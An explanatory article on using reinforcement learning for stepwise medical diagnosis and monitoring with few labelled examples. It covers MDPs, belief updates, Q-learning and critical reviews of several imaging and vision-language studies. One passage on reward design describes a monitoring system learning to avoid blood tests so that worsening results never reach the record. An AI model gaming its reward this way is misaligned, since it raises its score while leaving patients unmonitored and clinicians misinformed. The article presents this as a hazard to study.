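# Reinforcement learning for step-by-step diagnosis and patient monitoring with few labelled examples

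## How diagnosis and monitoring become sequences of decisions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn which actions to choose. Medical researchers have tried it since the 1990s, mostly for choosing drugs and doses, and some have applied it to diagnosis and to monitoring hospital patients. Both tasks suit RL because they involve a series of decisions. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain asks some questions, orders a blood test, looks at the result, perhaps orders another, and eventually decides she knows enough to make a diagnosis. On a ward, staff decide when to take the next measurement and when to call for help.

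Most diagnostic software leaves those choices out. Its developers collect labelled examples, which are cases with known answers, such as X-rays with the diagnosis attached, and train a model to reproduce the answers. This is called supervised learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) described supervised classification as the normal way to set up diagnosis by machine. The approach is attractive because hospitals already store images and test results next to a final diagnosis, and anyone can score a classifier by counting its correct answers on cases held back from training. But a classifier works only with the patient information it is given, and it usually needs a great many labelled examples.

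### What a label costs

A single label often takes only a few minutes of an expert's time, but a large dataset can take hundreds of hours. According to *RadAnnotate* (2026), marking up the findings in one chest X-ray report, and the relations between them, takes one to three minutes. At that rate, 50,000 reports would take between 800 and 2,500 hours. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, a project on lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), doctors spent about 82.5 hours outlining defects on 1,500 scans, an average of 3.3 minutes per scan. Keeping the doctors was harder, as five of the eight specialists in training who began the work left because their outlines were unsatisfactory or their schedules did not allow them to continue.

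Labels that require judgement about a whole patient take much longer. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, clinicians read complete intensive-care notes and judged how well the writers thought the patients were doing. The notes came from MIMIC, a family of public databases of de-identified hospital records from Boston that much RL research also uses. Labelling 300 notes took around 15 months, and ten of the fifteen clinicians quit, partly because of the training course required for access to the data. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that medical imaging studies rarely report the labelling time per image, so it is hard to tell how typical any of these figures are.

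Expert labels can also be wrong. In *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists diagnosed ultrasound images of six organs. The three senior readers were right 70.0% of the time on average, and the three junior readers 67.1%. Both groups were right less than 40% of the time on images of the ovary. Researchers who want reliable labels for such images may have to pay several experts per case, or wait for a biopsy or other confirmed outcome.

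Language models have recently made it much cheaper to label findings already written in radiology reports. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that labelling 4,200 reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, the same job took about $76 of computing and 6 to 12 hours of work on the instructions. The task was to tell whether a report affirms or denies a finding, and two human annotators agreed on it almost perfectly. This method relies on a radiologist having already examined the image and recorded the findings, so it can't provide labels where nobody has made the diagnosis yet.

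### What researchers hoped RL would add

Yu and colleagues wrote that the supervised approach needs many labels, does not represent how uncertainty develops during diagnosis, and can only choose from a limited list of answers. They said researchers were therefore becoming interested in treating diagnosis as a series of decisions and using RL to combine a small amount of labelled data with evidence from outside sources.

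The survey cited Ling, Hasan and colleagues (2017), *Diagnostic Inferencing via Improving Clinical Concept Extraction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for this claim. The paper's abstract describes RL as suitable because the task is complex and because of the "unavailability of sufficient annotated data". So the claim began as a reason for trying RL, and nobody had yet shown that RL reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than a classifier needs.

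*Learning to Diagnose*, a companion paper by Ling, Hasan and colleagues (2017), describes a system that goes through a written case history one sentence at a time. It uses each sentence to search 37,245 Wikipedia pages on clinical medicine and 1,117 pages from the Mayo Clinic's website, and the search returns a candidate diagnosis. The system then accepts the candidate, rejects it, throws out all the candidates so far, or stops. During training it receives a point when a candidate matches the correct diagnosis, plus a score equal to the number of correct diagnoses on its list minus the number of incorrect ones.

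Much of the medical knowledge in this design is in the web pages. The labelled cases only have to teach the system which sentences and search results to trust, which is plausibly less to learn than the symptoms of every disease. It would take an experiment to find out whether a few dozen cases are enough. It is also unclear how much RL would contribute to any reduction in the number of labelled cases needed, since a supervised classifier can use the same web pages.

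### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward, and a discount factor.

In diagnosis, the state is what the system has on record about the patient at that moment, such as "male, 58, chest pain, no fever, first blood test normal". The actions are asking a question, ordering a test, or committing to a diagnosis. Each question or test adds an answer to the record and so changes the state, and the transition probabilities describe how likely each answer is. An episode is one complete case, which starts with the first information and ends when the system commits to a diagnosis. The reward is a number, and a designer might make it slightly negative for each test, very negative for a missed disease, and zero for a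 correct diagnosis. A classifier is the special case in which the only actions are diagnoses, so every episode is one step long.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that this need not be restrictive even in medicine, where history matters a good deal, because the designer can define the state as a summary of everything that has happened so far.

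A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total of the rewards over an episode:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, but if γ is lower, later rewards count for less.

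Monitoring uses the same five parts. The state holds the latest vital signs and laboratory values and the time since each was measured. The actions are to measure something, to wait, or to alert a clinician. The transitions include the course of the illness, since a patient can get worse while the system waits. The reward might subtract a little for each blood sample, more for a false alarm, and far more for an unnoticed deterioration. An episode can last a whole hospital stay, so the discount matters more than it does in a ten-question consultation. With one decision an hour and γ = 0.99, a harm one day ahead counts for 79% of its full weight, and a harm one week ahead for only 18%.

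Someone has to choose these reward values, and the system will try to maximize their total. Riachi and colleagues give an example that applies to monitoring. Suppose a system that orders tests loses reward whenever the record shows a worsening infection. It may learn to avoid regular blood tests, because skipping them keeps bad results out of the record. This would raise the total reward without helping the patient.

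The most important reward often arrives at the end of the episode, so it is also hard to tell which of twenty earlier questions contributed to it. Designers can add rewards along the way, but carelessly chosen ones change which policy is best. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, where Φ(s) is any score for a state, such as an estimated risk. Riachi and colleagues explain this result, which comes from earlier work by Ng and others.

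### The disease is hidden

A doctor sees symptoms and test results and has to infer the disease that produces them. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents the disease as a hidden state and the symptoms and test results as noisy observations of it. Two patients with identical records can have different diseases, and the right action for one may be wrong for the other.

The standard way to handle this is to carry a probability for each possible disease, called a belief, and to revise it after every observation. If b(d) is the present probability of disease d, and action a produces observation o, then Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

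$$b'(d)=\frac{P(o\mid d,a)\,b(d)}{\sum_{d'}P(o\mid d',a)\,b(d')}$$

The belief summarizes everything in the history that is relevant to the disease. Using it as the state turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, so the same methods apply.

Calculating exact beliefs requires the probability of every answer under every disease, and nobody knows these probabilities for most of medicine. Many diagnostic systems therefore keep the raw answers as their state and use a neural network for the inference. For example, *Towards Causality-Aware Inferring* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) codes each symptom as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for not sure.

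### A worked example: when to test and when to stop

In this example, 10% of patients have a disease, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it is positive in 90% of patients with the disease and negative in 90% of those without it. The reward is −1 for running the test, −20 for missing the disease, −5 for diagnosing it in a healthy patient, and 0 for a correct answer. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with no discounting.

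Suppose first that the system makes a diagnosis without ordering a test. Calling every patient healthy misses the 10% who are ill, for an expected penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Calling every patient ill misdiagnoses the 90% who are healthy, for an expected penalty of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The best diagnosis without a test is therefore "healthy".

Now add one test. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive. The other 900 are healthy, and 90 of those test positive too. Bayes' rule says the same in probabilities:

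$$P(\text{ill}\mid +)=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.18}=0.5$$

$$P(\text{ill}\mid -)=\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.9}=\frac{0.01}{0.82}\approx 0.012$$

After a positive result, diagnosing the disease is better than calling the patient healthy, because its expected cost is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 rather than 0.5 × 20 = 10. After a negative result, calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of 0.012 × 20, or about 0.24. Results are positive 18% of the time and negative 82% of the time. Including the test's own cost of 1, the plan's expected cost is 1 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.82 × 0.24, or about 1.65, so the test is worth doing.

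A positive result on the first test leaves the probability of disease at 50%. Assume that a second test makes its errors independently of the first. A second positive then raises the probability to 90%, a second negative lowers it to 10%, and the two results are equally likely. After a second positive, the system diagnoses the disease, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. After a second negative, it calls the patient healthy, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Including the cost of the second test, the total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.25, compared with 2.5 for stopping after the first positive. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for stopping too soon, when someone settles on a diagnosis before gathering the information that would change it. The full plan, with a second test only after a positive result, has an expected cost of 1 + 0.18 × 2.25 + 0.82 × 0.24, or about 1.6.

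| Probability of disease | How it arises | Best answer now | Cost of stopping now | Cost of one more test, then stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | one negative | healthy | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| 10% | before any test | healthy | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 50% | one positive | ill | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 90% | two positives | ill | 0.50 | 1.50 |

In the top and bottom rows, another test would waste money because neither result would change the answer. If the system can repeat the test without limit, testing is the best action when the probability is between about 7.4% and 62%. Outside this range, the system should commit to an answer. The next action therefore has to depend on the last result. Giving every patient two tests regardless of the first result would cost about 2.4 per patient, more than testing nobody.

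The two-test plan can be improved slightly. A positive result followed by a negative one returns the probability to its starting value of 10%, where another test is worthwhile. Testing until the probability falls to 1.2% or rises to 90% lowers the cost to about 1.57. These figures assume that test errors are independent. If something in the patient's blood causes a false positive, it will cause another the next day. In the extreme case where the second result always matches the first, repeating positive tests raises the cost to 1.83.

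The best policy also depends on the chosen costs. If a missed disease cost 10 instead of 20, calling everyone healthy would cost 1 on average, the same as the test alone, and the best policy would be never to test. Yu and colleagues raise this concern about medical RL in general, noting that designers choose somewhat arbitrary rewards and that it is often unclear how other values would have changed the result.

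In monitoring, the probability of illness also changes with time. Suppose a patient's probability is 1.2% after a negative result, and 2% of patients who are still well fall ill each hour. If the system only waits, the probability rises to about 7% after three hours and 9% after four. With the same costs, another test becomes worthwhile during the fourth hour, when the probability passes 7.4%, even though the record contains nothing new.

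### Learning the values from experience

The example could be solved with arithmetic, without learning, because the prevalence and error rates were known. RL is for the usual case where they are unknown. Q-learning, one of the most widely used RL methods, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. At the start of the example, Q is −2 for "healthy", −4.5 for "ill" and about −1.57 for "test", so the system tests.

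The estimates begin as guesses. Each time the system takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it corrects the guess:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the difference between the outcome, including the best value now available from s′, and the current estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the outcome. Suppose the estimate for diagnosing the disease after one positive result is −2, and α is 0.1. A patient with one positive result receives the diagnosis and turns out to be healthy, for a reward of −5. The episode ends there, so there is no later value to add, and the estimate moves to −2 + 0.1 × (−5 + 2) = −2.3. If the patient had been ill, the reward would have been 0 and the estimate would have moved to −1.8. Half of such patients are ill, so over many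 cases the estimate hovers around −2.5.

The system could receive −5 only because somebody had established that the patient was healthy, so RL still needs the correct answer at the end of the case, as a classifier does. RL does not need an expert to mark the best question at every step, which would be a great deal of work. For monitoring, recorded events such as death or a transfer to intensive care can sometimes serve as the correct answer without an expert's help. A simulator can also run one labelled case many times with the questions in different orders, but the disease is the same in every run.

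Q-learning provably finds the right values if the system tries every action in every state infinitely often. This is impossible in practice, since even thirty symptoms, each recorded as yes, no or unknown, make about 200 trillion states. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of values with a neural network that estimates them from the state, so experience with one patient also shifts the estimates for similar ones. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, explain the two additions that keep its training stable. Successive steps of one case are too similar, so the method stores past steps in a "replay buffer" and trains on batches drawn from it. The network's own estimates also form part of the target it is trained towards, so a second copy, the "target network", supplies those estimates and is updated only occasionally. A DQN still tends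 to overrate its actions, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours whichever happens to be too high.

These methods all need a lot of data. In a later chapter on future work, Yu and colleagues write that recent progress in RL, especially deep RL, has depended on large numbers of training samples. They list learning from small data as an open problem, citing rare diseases and images labelled by experts as examples. This is in tension with the hope, expressed in the same survey, that RL would need few labels. Both can hold if the samples are steps that are easy to simulate and only the final answers are hard to obtain, but the approach then depends heavily on the simulation.

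### Simulators and old records

A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes take actions that currently look bad. A common rule is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. With real patients, the random action might be to send someone home with a heart attack, or to raise no alarm while a patient's blood pressure falls. Yu and colleagues observe that a fatal medical mistake cannot be undone, whereas a robot that has fallen over can be set upright. Liu and colleagues call trial and error in the clinic unethical and costly, and add that some RL methods need a fresh batch of experience after every change to the policy. The policy would also perform worst at the start of training, when it needs the most practice.

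Researchers have two ways around this. One is to let the system learn online, by acting and seeing what follows, with a simulated patient. This is a program that answers the system's questions from a stored or generated case. Exploration is then fast and harms nobody, but the answers can be unrealistic. Earlier simulators of the kind Lin and colleagues examined looked up each answer in one recorded consultation. When the system asked about a symptom that the real doctor had never raised, the program replied "not sure", although a real patient would usually have known. Lin and colleagues argue that more records of the same kind do not remove the resulting bias.

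The other way is offline RL, which learns from recorded cases without trying new actions. Q-learning allows this because its update can use steps that someone else chose. MIMIC is a common source of these records. The patients and their outcomes are real, but the records contain only what clinicians did. If they never ordered a test for a certain kind of patient, the data hold no result for it, and the network's estimate of the value of ordering it is a guess. Researchers also can't run the finished policy and count its mistakes. They have to use other people's decisions to estimate how it would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation and has its own problems.

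## Experiments with a few dozen labelled images

Some of the most dramatic claims that RL needs few labels come from work on diagnosis from a single image. This task looks like a poor fit for RL because, once the scan exists, there are no further questions or tests to choose, and the only decision left is the diagnosis. To use RL, researchers had to build an episode around this one-step problem.

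In an early attempt in 2008, Netto and colleagues used Q-learning to classify lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant, with preliminary results. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, the state was five measurements of the nodule's shape, and the system looked for the shortest path from that state to a known benign or malignant pattern.

### How one image becomes an episode

In *Deep reinforcement learning-based image classification achieves perfect testing set accuracy*, Stember and Shalu (2021) used 60 two-dimensional MRI slices from BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans. Thirty slices showed a high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour, and a neuroradiologist judged the other thirty to look normal. Fifteen of each kind went into the training set and fifteen into the test set.

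The program lays a faint red tint over the greyscale slice, and this tinted picture is the first state. The network has two actions, answering "normal" or "tumour". A correct answer earns +1 and makes the next tint green, while a wrong answer earns −1 and makes it red. An episode has five such steps.

The network is a deep Q-network (DQN) that learns by the usual Q-learning update, a form of temporal-difference learning, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. At the start of training, 70% of its answers are random. Its replay buffer holds 1,500 steps from 300 episodes, and each training batch contains 32 of these steps.

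In the test, the network answered once per image, always starting from the red tint. It got all 30 right, a level it had reached within 200 episodes. A supervised network with nearly the same layers, trained on the same 30 images, got 17 of 30 right (57%).

The test could have only one step, because changing the tint correctly requires someone to supply the right answer. The system therefore makes a sequence of decisions only during training.

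### Checking the result

A perfect score on 30 images is compatible with a fair number of errors on later ones. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of 30 correct answers is p³⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.884, so the exact 95% interval runs from about 88% to 100%. For the supervised network's 17 out of 30, it runs from about 37% to 75%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance in the selection of test images can't explain the difference. But the intervals don't account for random variation in training, and Stember and Shalu report only one split of the images. They also don't mention whether slices from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

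The choice of baseline is a bigger worry. Standard remedies for small training sets in radiology include starting from a network pretrained on other images, adding flipped or rotated copies of the training images (augmentation), and regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples. Stember and Shalu mention none of these for their supervised network. It may also have been trained less than the DQN. They write that its remaining settings matched the DQN's. If those included the batch size of 32, each pass through the 30 images was a single update, and the supervised network received 300 updates, compared with 1,500 for the DQN.

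The tint probably does not explain the result, because every test image starts out red and the colour therefore cannot reveal the label. In training, green means that the network's last answer was right, but the network has no record of that answer. Colour and label could still be correlated for a while. If the network is calling every image "tumour", for example, all the green images contain tumours. But a network that relied on this correlation would do badly on an entirely red test set.

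A follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning with automated label extraction from clinical reports* (Stember and Shalu, 2021), moved to three-dimensional scans from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The scans were either normal or showed brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body. A language model took the labels from the radiologists' written reports. The researchers had trained it on 90 other reports, compared in pairs to make 4,005 training examples, and its labels were correct for every scan. A neuroradiologist had also checked the scans, so this study did not save any expert work.

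With 90 training scans, the DQN was correct on 56 of 61 test scans (92%, with a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 97%), and the supervised network was correct on 66%. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers shrank each slice to 64 × 64 pixels. They left out patients whose metastases the neuroradiologist could not readily see at that size, which removed some of the hardest cases.

The supervised network classified all 61 test scans as normal, which was correct for 40 of them. This is odd because 50 of the 90 training scans contained metastases, so a network that had learned only which answer was more common would have classified every scan as containing a tumour. Something probably went wrong in the supervised network's training, which makes the DQN's lead over it weak evidence about supervised learning in general.

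The same group did use a regularised baseline in a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning for fMRI prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Stember, Stember and colleagues, 2022), which trained on brain-connectivity data from 100 people and tested on 100 others. The supervised network again gave everyone the same answer and was right 41% of the time. RL's accuracy peaked at 64% during training. Giving everyone the opposite answer would have scored 59%, which is well inside the 95% interval for 64 out of 100 (about 54% to 73%). The 64% is also biased upward, because it is the peak of a noisy curve measured on the test set.

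Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning in medical image analysis*, found only two papers in which an RL agent did the classifying itself. Both were by Stember and Shalu, and the reviewers wrote that the claimed advantage on small training sets still needed validation by others. Stember and Shalu disclose that they have pursued a provisional patent on the method.

### Searching for a tumour

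Stember and Shalu had started with a different task, finding the tumour in a slice known to contain one. This is a more natural use of RL because each action moves the system to a new place in the image.

The first of these studies, *Deep reinforcement learning to detect brain lesions on MRI* (Stember and Shalu, 2020), trained on 70 slices and tested on 30. The RL system ended up inside the tumour 85% of the time, compared with about 7% for a supervised network that predicted the tumour's coordinates. However, the RL system moved only along a path of points where a radiologist had looked, recorded earlier with an eye tracker, and it had such a path for the test images too. The researchers assumed that the radiologist had looked at the tumour at least once, so the path would cross it and the system only had to learn where to stop.

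The second study, *Reinforcement learning using Deep Q networks and Q learning* (Stember and Shalu, 2022), removed the eye tracking and divided each slice into a grid of 16 square blocks. The system was again trained on 30 images. It started at the top left and could stay put, move down or move right. After 20 steps it was on the tumour in 70% of the 30 test images, compared with 11% for the supervised network. When the researchers swapped the training and test sets, RL scored 70% again. The earlier experiments lacked this useful check.

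But the two methods were scored differently. RL succeeded if its block, 60 pixels wide, touched any part of the tumour, while the supervised network had to place a single point inside it. Suppose the tumour is a square 40 pixels wide in a slice of 240 × 240 pixels. A randomly chosen point falls inside it 2.8% of the time. The tumour touches 2.8 of the 16 blocks on average, so a randomly chosen block succeeds about 17% of the time, six times as often, because of the scoring rule alone. A better comparison would have scored both methods on blocks and included a policy that always moves to the same central block.

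RL also had more detailed labels to learn from. Its rewards came from a hand-drawn outline of the tumour, which shows whether each position is on target. In the 2020 study, the supervised network's error was the distance to a single point, the centre of a box around that outline.

Stember and Shalu argue that RL should need fewer images because supervised learning learns where the tumour is, while RL also learns from all the places where it isn't, and so learns more about the image as a whole. That is plausible for a search. It also supports using the whole outline, which a supervised network can do by learning to label every block as tumour or not.

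### How much information a reward carries

The same explanation does not work for classifying a whole image, because the network sees the complete image at every step and there are only two possible answers.

Call the image x, the correct label y, the network's answer a and the reward r. With two possible labels, anyone who knows a and r can work out y. If "tumour" earned −1, the slice was normal. Trying the other answer as well would reveal nothing new. The reward therefore contains the same information as the label, and it can never contain more:

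$$I(y;r\mid x,a)\;\le\;H(y\mid x)$$

The left side is the information the reward gives about the label, and the right side is how uncertain the label was initially. With more than two options, the reward usually gives less information than the label would, because a wrong answer rules out only one option. For four equally likely options, learning whether a random guess was right gives 0.81 bits on average, while the label gives 2 bits. Replaying old steps adds no information, and the 1,500 steps in Stember and Shalu's buffer all derive from 30 labels.

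Looking ahead doesn't help either. The answer changes the next tint, but it has no effect on which answer will be correct next or on how many steps remain. If V is the best total reward obtainable from the next step on, the values of the two answers are:

$$Q(\text{right})=1+\gamma V,\qquad Q(\text{wrong})=-1+\gamma V$$

The future term is the same for both answers, so their values always differ by 2. At the start of a five-step episode with γ = 0.99, the right answer has a value of 4.90 and the wrong one 2.90. A one-step problem with rewards of 1 and −1 would rank the answers the same way. Neither the reward nor the sequence adds anything, so any gain over supervised learning must come from the training procedure.

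The best reply is that two networks trained differently on the same labels can perform very differently on new images. The DQN sees each slice in two tints, its targets shift as its own estimates change, and it minimises squared error, whereas the supervised network used a different loss. Any of these differences might reduce memorising. To test this, a supervised network could be trained on the same tinted slices, with +1 and −1 as targets, the same loss and the same number of updates. If it also scored 100%, RL would be unnecessary. Stember and Shalu did not run this comparison.

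The argument does not apply in the same way when the system's actions determine what it finds out next, as they do when it asks questions or orders tests. A designer can also add information by penalising some mistakes more than others, as in a later skin-cancer model, but a supervised loss can include the same weights.

Reviews of RL in medical imaging differ on how much data it needs, depending on whether they count labels or training steps. Hu and colleagues list RL's low need for annotation as an advantage, while Elmekki, Islam and colleagues (2025) write in *Comprehensive review of reinforcement learning for medical ultrasound imaging* that RL algorithms need vast amounts of data to start building a policy.

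### Vision-language models trained on small sets

Since 2025, researchers have tried small-sample RL on vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in text. These models have already learned from huge collections of pictures and writing, so a few hundred medical examples only have to adjust abilities the models partly have. The choice of training procedure could therefore make a real difference.

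Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLM-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that has the model answer each question several times and compares the results. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a letter. It received one point for following the required format and up to one more for the right choice. If the rewards for one question are r₁ to r₆, then answer i gets the score

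$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Suppose all six answers follow the format and two are correct, so that the rewards are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The correct answers score about +1.41 and the others about −0.71. If all six are correct, or all six wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Pan and colleagues also trained the same model on the same 600 questions by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a pretrained model to reproduce the correct letters. They tested both versions on 300 new questions for each type of scan. Neither version's medical training included CT or X-ray questions.

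| Test questions | Random guessing | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 25.0% | 61.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| CT | 30.3% | 50.7% | 54.3% | 70.3% |
| X-ray | 26.0% | 53.0% | 34.0% | 69.0% |

On MRI, RL beat supervised fine-tuning by only four questions out of 300, so the experiment gives little reason to think that RL gets more accuracy from the same labels on familiar images. RL's advantage appears on unfamiliar images, partly because supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on them. On X-rays, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 19 points from its level before training, while RL raised it by 16 points.

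The questions were also fairly easy, and some asked only which organ or tissue the picture shows. Pan and colleagues report that training failed to converge for other types of image, such as pathology slides, and that performance fell substantially without a list of options. The model's written reasoning was sometimes empty or supported a different answer from the one the model gave.

The written reasoning probably doesn't explain the gain. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on one type of image at a time and tested it on eight types. Average accuracy was 69.9% with written reasoning and 72.5% without it. RL beat supervised fine-tuning by about 16 points in this study too, but the training data came from a pool of 89,000 questions, with thousands for each type of image.

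Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation*, come closest to testing the claim about few labels, because they varied the number of labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on eight sets of small medical images at 10, 20 and 256 "shots", a term that usually means labelled examples per class. Average accuracy was 35.2% for RL and 32.0% for supervised fine-tuning at 10 shots, 40.5% and 37.6% at 20, and 57.2% and 46.1% at 256.

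RL's lead grew from 3 points to 11 as labels were added, whereas it should have shrunk if RL were especially good with very few labels. At 20 shots RL was worse on five of the eight sets, and its average was higher because of large gains on pneumonia X-rays and retinal scans. The gain on breast ultrasound at 256 shots also does not seem to reflect better diagnosis. The untrained model scored 26.92% and the RL-trained model 73.07%. These figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the first model always gave one of the two possible answers and the second always gave the other. Without this set, the lead at 256 shots falls from 11 points to 8.

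Some of the improvement in the study came from written descriptions of what each condition looks like. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write them, checked them with medical professionals and added them to the prompt. With these descriptions, RL at 20 shots reached 48.1%, more than supervised fine-tuning achieved at 256 shots without them. RL was not responsible for all of this saving in labels, since the descriptions also raised supervised fine-tuning at 256 shots to 52.9%.

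Fine-tuning a model to answer in words may not be the best way to use labels for this kind of task. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family to name types of blood cell, and it was right 13% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the model's unchanged internal image features scored 96%. Yang and colleagues' RL-trained model reached 59% on the blood-cell set at 256 shots. The models differ in size, and the number of labels probably differed too, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a linear classifier is a supervised method that takes little compute to train, and it belongs among the baselines in any study of small samples.

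To see what RL changes in a model, Jeddi and colleagues also measured how often its single best answer was correct on each task, and how often at least one of 16 sampled answers was. RL raised the first figure, but the second limited how far it could rise. When they trained on one type of image and tested on a very different one, accuracy hardly changed. This fits the way GRPO works, since it can only reward a correct answer that the model has already produced. Supervised fine-tuning on medical data raised both figures, and the researchers recommend using it first wherever the model rarely finds the right answer.

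Jeddi and colleagues' result on unfamiliar images is less encouraging than Pan and colleagues'. This may be because Pan and colleagues' questions had much the same form for MRI, CT and X-ray, so skill at answering them could carry over from one type of image to another, while Jeddi and colleagues switched between tasks with entirely different sets of answers, such as from retinal scans to tissue slides.

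In a study of chest X-rays, RL made performance on unfamiliar data worse. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a medical model on 2,000 X-rays with written explanations, then trained it with GRPO on another 1,000. The RL stage improved results by 23% on CheXpert, a Stanford collection with the same labelling scheme as the training data, but results fell by 19% on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health.

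Pan and colleagues trained their supervised model to output a single letter, whereas Berger and colleagues trained theirs on full explanations. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote these explanations after being given the correct labels, following instructions that the researchers had refined with radiologists. Explanations contain much more information than a letter, and the model may have learned features from them that hold across hospitals. If so, RL's advantage on unfamiliar images in MedVLM-R1 is partly due to how little information the supervised model had to learn from.

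RL can sometimes replace explanations of this kind with simpler labels. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) used 25,000 synthetic reports for supervised training instead of 100,000, and accuracy dropped. RL on 227,000 cases, using only the list of abnormalities in each, then recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This reduced the need for detailed text but required a very large number of ordinary labels.

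More recently, *GRASP* (2026) combined supervised learning and RL, mixing them according to how each group of sampled answers turns out. It addresses the questions on which a model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong, where GRPO has nothing to compare. It needs only short correct answers as labels. It outperformed every other training objective in the comparison, both on familiar data and on open-ended questions about unfamiliar data.

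## Experiments on health records and clinical notes

A stored health record allows an RL system to make more decisions than a single scan does. The record contains symptoms, test results and a final diagnosis. A researcher can hide all of these, let the system choose one symptom or test result to reveal at a time, and compare its answer with the recorded diagnosis at the end. Each episode is a series of decisions because the system's choices determine what information it has.

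### Web pages in place of labels

Ling and colleagues published two systems in 2017 that use medical web pages to make up for scarce labels. The one described earlier reads a case history sentence by sentence and accepts or rejects the diagnosis that each search returns. Its weakness is the search, which can miss the correct diagnosis. In one test case, a 31-year-old woman with rheumatic fever had fever, chest pain and pain in several joints. The searches based on her four-sentence history returned premenstrual syndrome, a swelling of the newborn scalp, a rare joint disorder and an intestinal parasite. The system correctly rejected all four and ended with no diagnosis.

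The system in *Diagnostic Inferencing*, the other paper by Ling and colleagues, tries to improve the clinical concepts that represent the case. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a program called MetaMap extracts concepts such as "fever" from the case history and the symptom sections of Wikipedia and Mayo Clinic articles. The state consists of the patient's current concepts and the candidate concepts from an outside article. The system can accept or reject the candidates, and the reward is high when the candidates fit the patient's diagnosis better than the current concepts do. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), the reward relies on a knowledge base that links concepts to diagnoses. Accepting a concept changes the list that the system compares with the next article, so early choices affect later ones.

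Ling and colleagues tested their method on cases from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which evaluates search systems and has included a task on clinical decision support. Liu and colleagues say the dataset has 30 cases. Ling and colleagues report that the method beat strong baselines that did not use RL, but they call the study preliminary.

Ling and colleagues trained the sentence-reading system on 30 cases of the same kind, each written up in three ways to make 90 samples, and tested it on 30 other cases. In the table, precision is the share of listed diagnoses that were correct, recall is the share of correct diagnoses that the method listed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

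| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 4.4% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| Text search | 7.3% | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| Concept graph | 9.0% | 44.8% | 14.9% |
| DQN | 10.3% | 33.3% | 15.7% |

The DQN and the supervised classifier both found a third of the correct diagnoses, but the DQN's F1 was twice as high because a larger share of its suggestions were right. The DQN also had more information, since it received the words of each sentence, while the classifier received only 13 scores for how well a sentence matched a web page.

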